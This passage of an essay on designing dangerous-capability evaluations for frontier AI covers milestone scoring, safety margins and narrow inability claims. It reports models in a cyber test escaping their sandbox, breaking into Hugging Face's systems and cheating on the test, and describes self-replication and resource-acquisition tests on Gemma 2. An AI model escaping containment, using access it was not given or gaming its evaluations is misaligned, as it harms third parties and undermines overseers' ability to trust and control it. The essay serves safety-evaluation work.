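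Righetti's condition is that the company can still tighten the safeguards after release, which rules out models whose weights anyone can download. He adds that the arrangement fails if the danger between trials is intolerable or the next trial is too far away. Tighter safeguards also can't undo what someone has already done with the model. Recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took months to build, so he wants companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed.

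The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI similarly separates quick from thorough assessment. Developers who follow its *Safety & Security Chapter*, available online from the Future of Life Institute, run lighter tests throughout a model's life and a full assessment before release. They can do less if they show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk, and there must be no other known reason to think it more dangerous.

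Comparing a model with a reference model is a better use of gradable tests than setting a fixed pass mark, because a test can compare two similar models even if it doesn't measure the whole capability accurately. But the comparison will miss improvements in anything the benchmarks leave out, and it is no more reliable than the assessment of the reference model. The Code accepts as references some models that were on the market before it was published, even if they never went through the full assessment it describes.

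### Score milestones and help the model past obstacles

A model that gets stuck at step 3 of a seven-step attack scores zero, and the testers learn nothing about steps 4 to 7. They could instead give credit for each milestone and, when the model gets stuck, supply what it needs to continue. Suppose it then succeeds at each of the last four steps 90% of the time. The testers could still claim that the model cannot complete the attack alone, but not that it is no use to an attacker, because someone who can do step 3 themselves could have the model do the last four steps, and it would complete them all about 66% of the time.

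Google's report on the open-weight model *Gemma 2* (2024) includes tests of whether the model could copy itself to other machines and obtain the resources to keep running. Testers recorded the milestones it reached and measured, in bits, how much information an expert would have to supply for it to finish. One bit settles a yes-or-no question, so telling a model which of eight equally likely options to choose takes three bits. Gemma 2 reached more milestones than the older Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but could not complete even the easiest task, installing a Bitcoin wallet.

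AISI uses milestones on its simulated networks. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* also describes automatic graders that read the records and summarise where agents get stuck, which helps when there are hundreds or thousands of runs. When Claude Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower in April 2026, it remained unclear whether the model could handle the industrial equipment. Helping it past the step where it got stuck could have settled that question.

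The right way to score a task depends on the claim. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends counting complete successes when the worry is that a system will act alone, and partial successes when the worry is that it will help a person. The help testers give the model should match the resources the attacker in the risk model already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares those resources to a partly built ladder. AI adds some rungs, but a state starts with many more than a novice does. Testers who give a model only the help a novice could provide therefore learn little about what a state could do with it.

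Milestones are seldom equally difficult, so a model that has completed 22 of 32 steps may be close to finishing or may still face the hardest part. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a system for rating how difficult each step would be for a person, usually from 0 to 10, across skills that include social engineering and avoiding detection. Its example is a ten-step attack based on the methods of a Russian espionage group. The hardest step scores 3.4 and the whole attack scores 5.4. Part of the difference comes from a separate score for planning and coordination, which no single step tests. Irregular already uses the system for its own tests.

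Milestones still follow a route the designers planned, so a model that takes a different route may get no credit. A hint can also give away the idea behind the next step, in which case the model may pass that step without having the ability it is meant to test.

### Set the alarm below the danger level

A threshold at the exact level where a model becomes dangerous works only if the test never understates ability. The Code of Practice therefore requires a safety margin. Under the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the margin must allow for weak elicitation, improvements after the assessment, and how accurate similar assessments have been. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

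In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. In half the runs, the researchers also told the models how well each answer had scored.

| Test | Usual token limit | Larger limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
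| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

No single margin would suit all five tests, so developers have to measure it on the test they use. Even a measured margin may be too small. On a separate set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. The gain from repeated attempts also depends on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 9 points when models did not know whether their answers were right and 25 when they did. An attacker usually knows at once whether a password works, but may wait weeks to learn whether a laboratory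 procedure has worked.

Suppose a developer decides that a model would be dangerous if it could get 60% on some test with the best elicitation. If the scorer wrongly rejects one right answer in ten, a model at that level will score 54%. If the developer's own elicitation also falls short by 12 points, the model will score 42%, so the developer has to set the warning threshold there. But the 12 points is an average, and on Humanity's Last Exam the gains from better elicitation varied between models by about 10 points either way. Allowing for that variation lowers the threshold to 32%.

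The lower the alert threshold, the more often harmless models will reach it. Developers can make these false alarms less disruptive by starting with a mild response. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that family of models, describes one such response. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach the company's critical level for cyber uplift, but it had improved so much that Google began testing more often and speeding up its safeguards. No model reached the critical level in the additional tests.

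A margin protects against errors in the score, but it doesn't help if the test measures a skill that the dangerous ability does not require. Developers may also be tempted to shrink the margin once they know a model's score. Gekker and colleagues recommend that everyone agree on the threshold while designing the test, and that the test include tasks somewhat below the threshold so that testers can see when a model is approaching it.

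### Some tasks have no safe full version

Most of these remedies require results from something close to the whole task, but some dangerous tasks have no complete harmless version. A trial with a harmless virus leaves out the difficulty of obtaining dangerous materials unnoticed. In AI research, the most realistic test is to let the system run a real research programme, but if the system succeeds, the company is already using the capability it wanted to rule out.

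Realistic cyber tests can do harm. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. The models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot fully reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and should not try to. CSIS also asks assessors to disclose those limits with their results.

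### Claim only what the tests covered

When testers cannot run the whole task, the developer can still narrow the claim. AISI words its own results this way. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task and in AISI's setup, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. The estimate applied only to tasks similar to the ones AISI had used.

An inability claim could be just as specific. "This model cannot attack industrial systems" might become "this version, working alone with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, failed all ten attempts at a seven-step attack on an undefended practice network". The claim should also make clear when it would stop applying. The Code calls for developers to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. A new version of the model should be one of these conditions,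 as the Cooling Tower results showed. Gekker and colleagues advise testers to estimate, before building a set of tests, how long it will stay useful.

Narrowing a claim makes it more likely to be true but less useful for the decision it supports. The companies' frameworks set thresholds for broad abilities, and ten failures on one practice network do not show that a model is below those thresholds. The developer still has to argue from the narrow result to a conclusion about the broad ability, but with a narrow claim readers can see how much of that argument rests on judgement.
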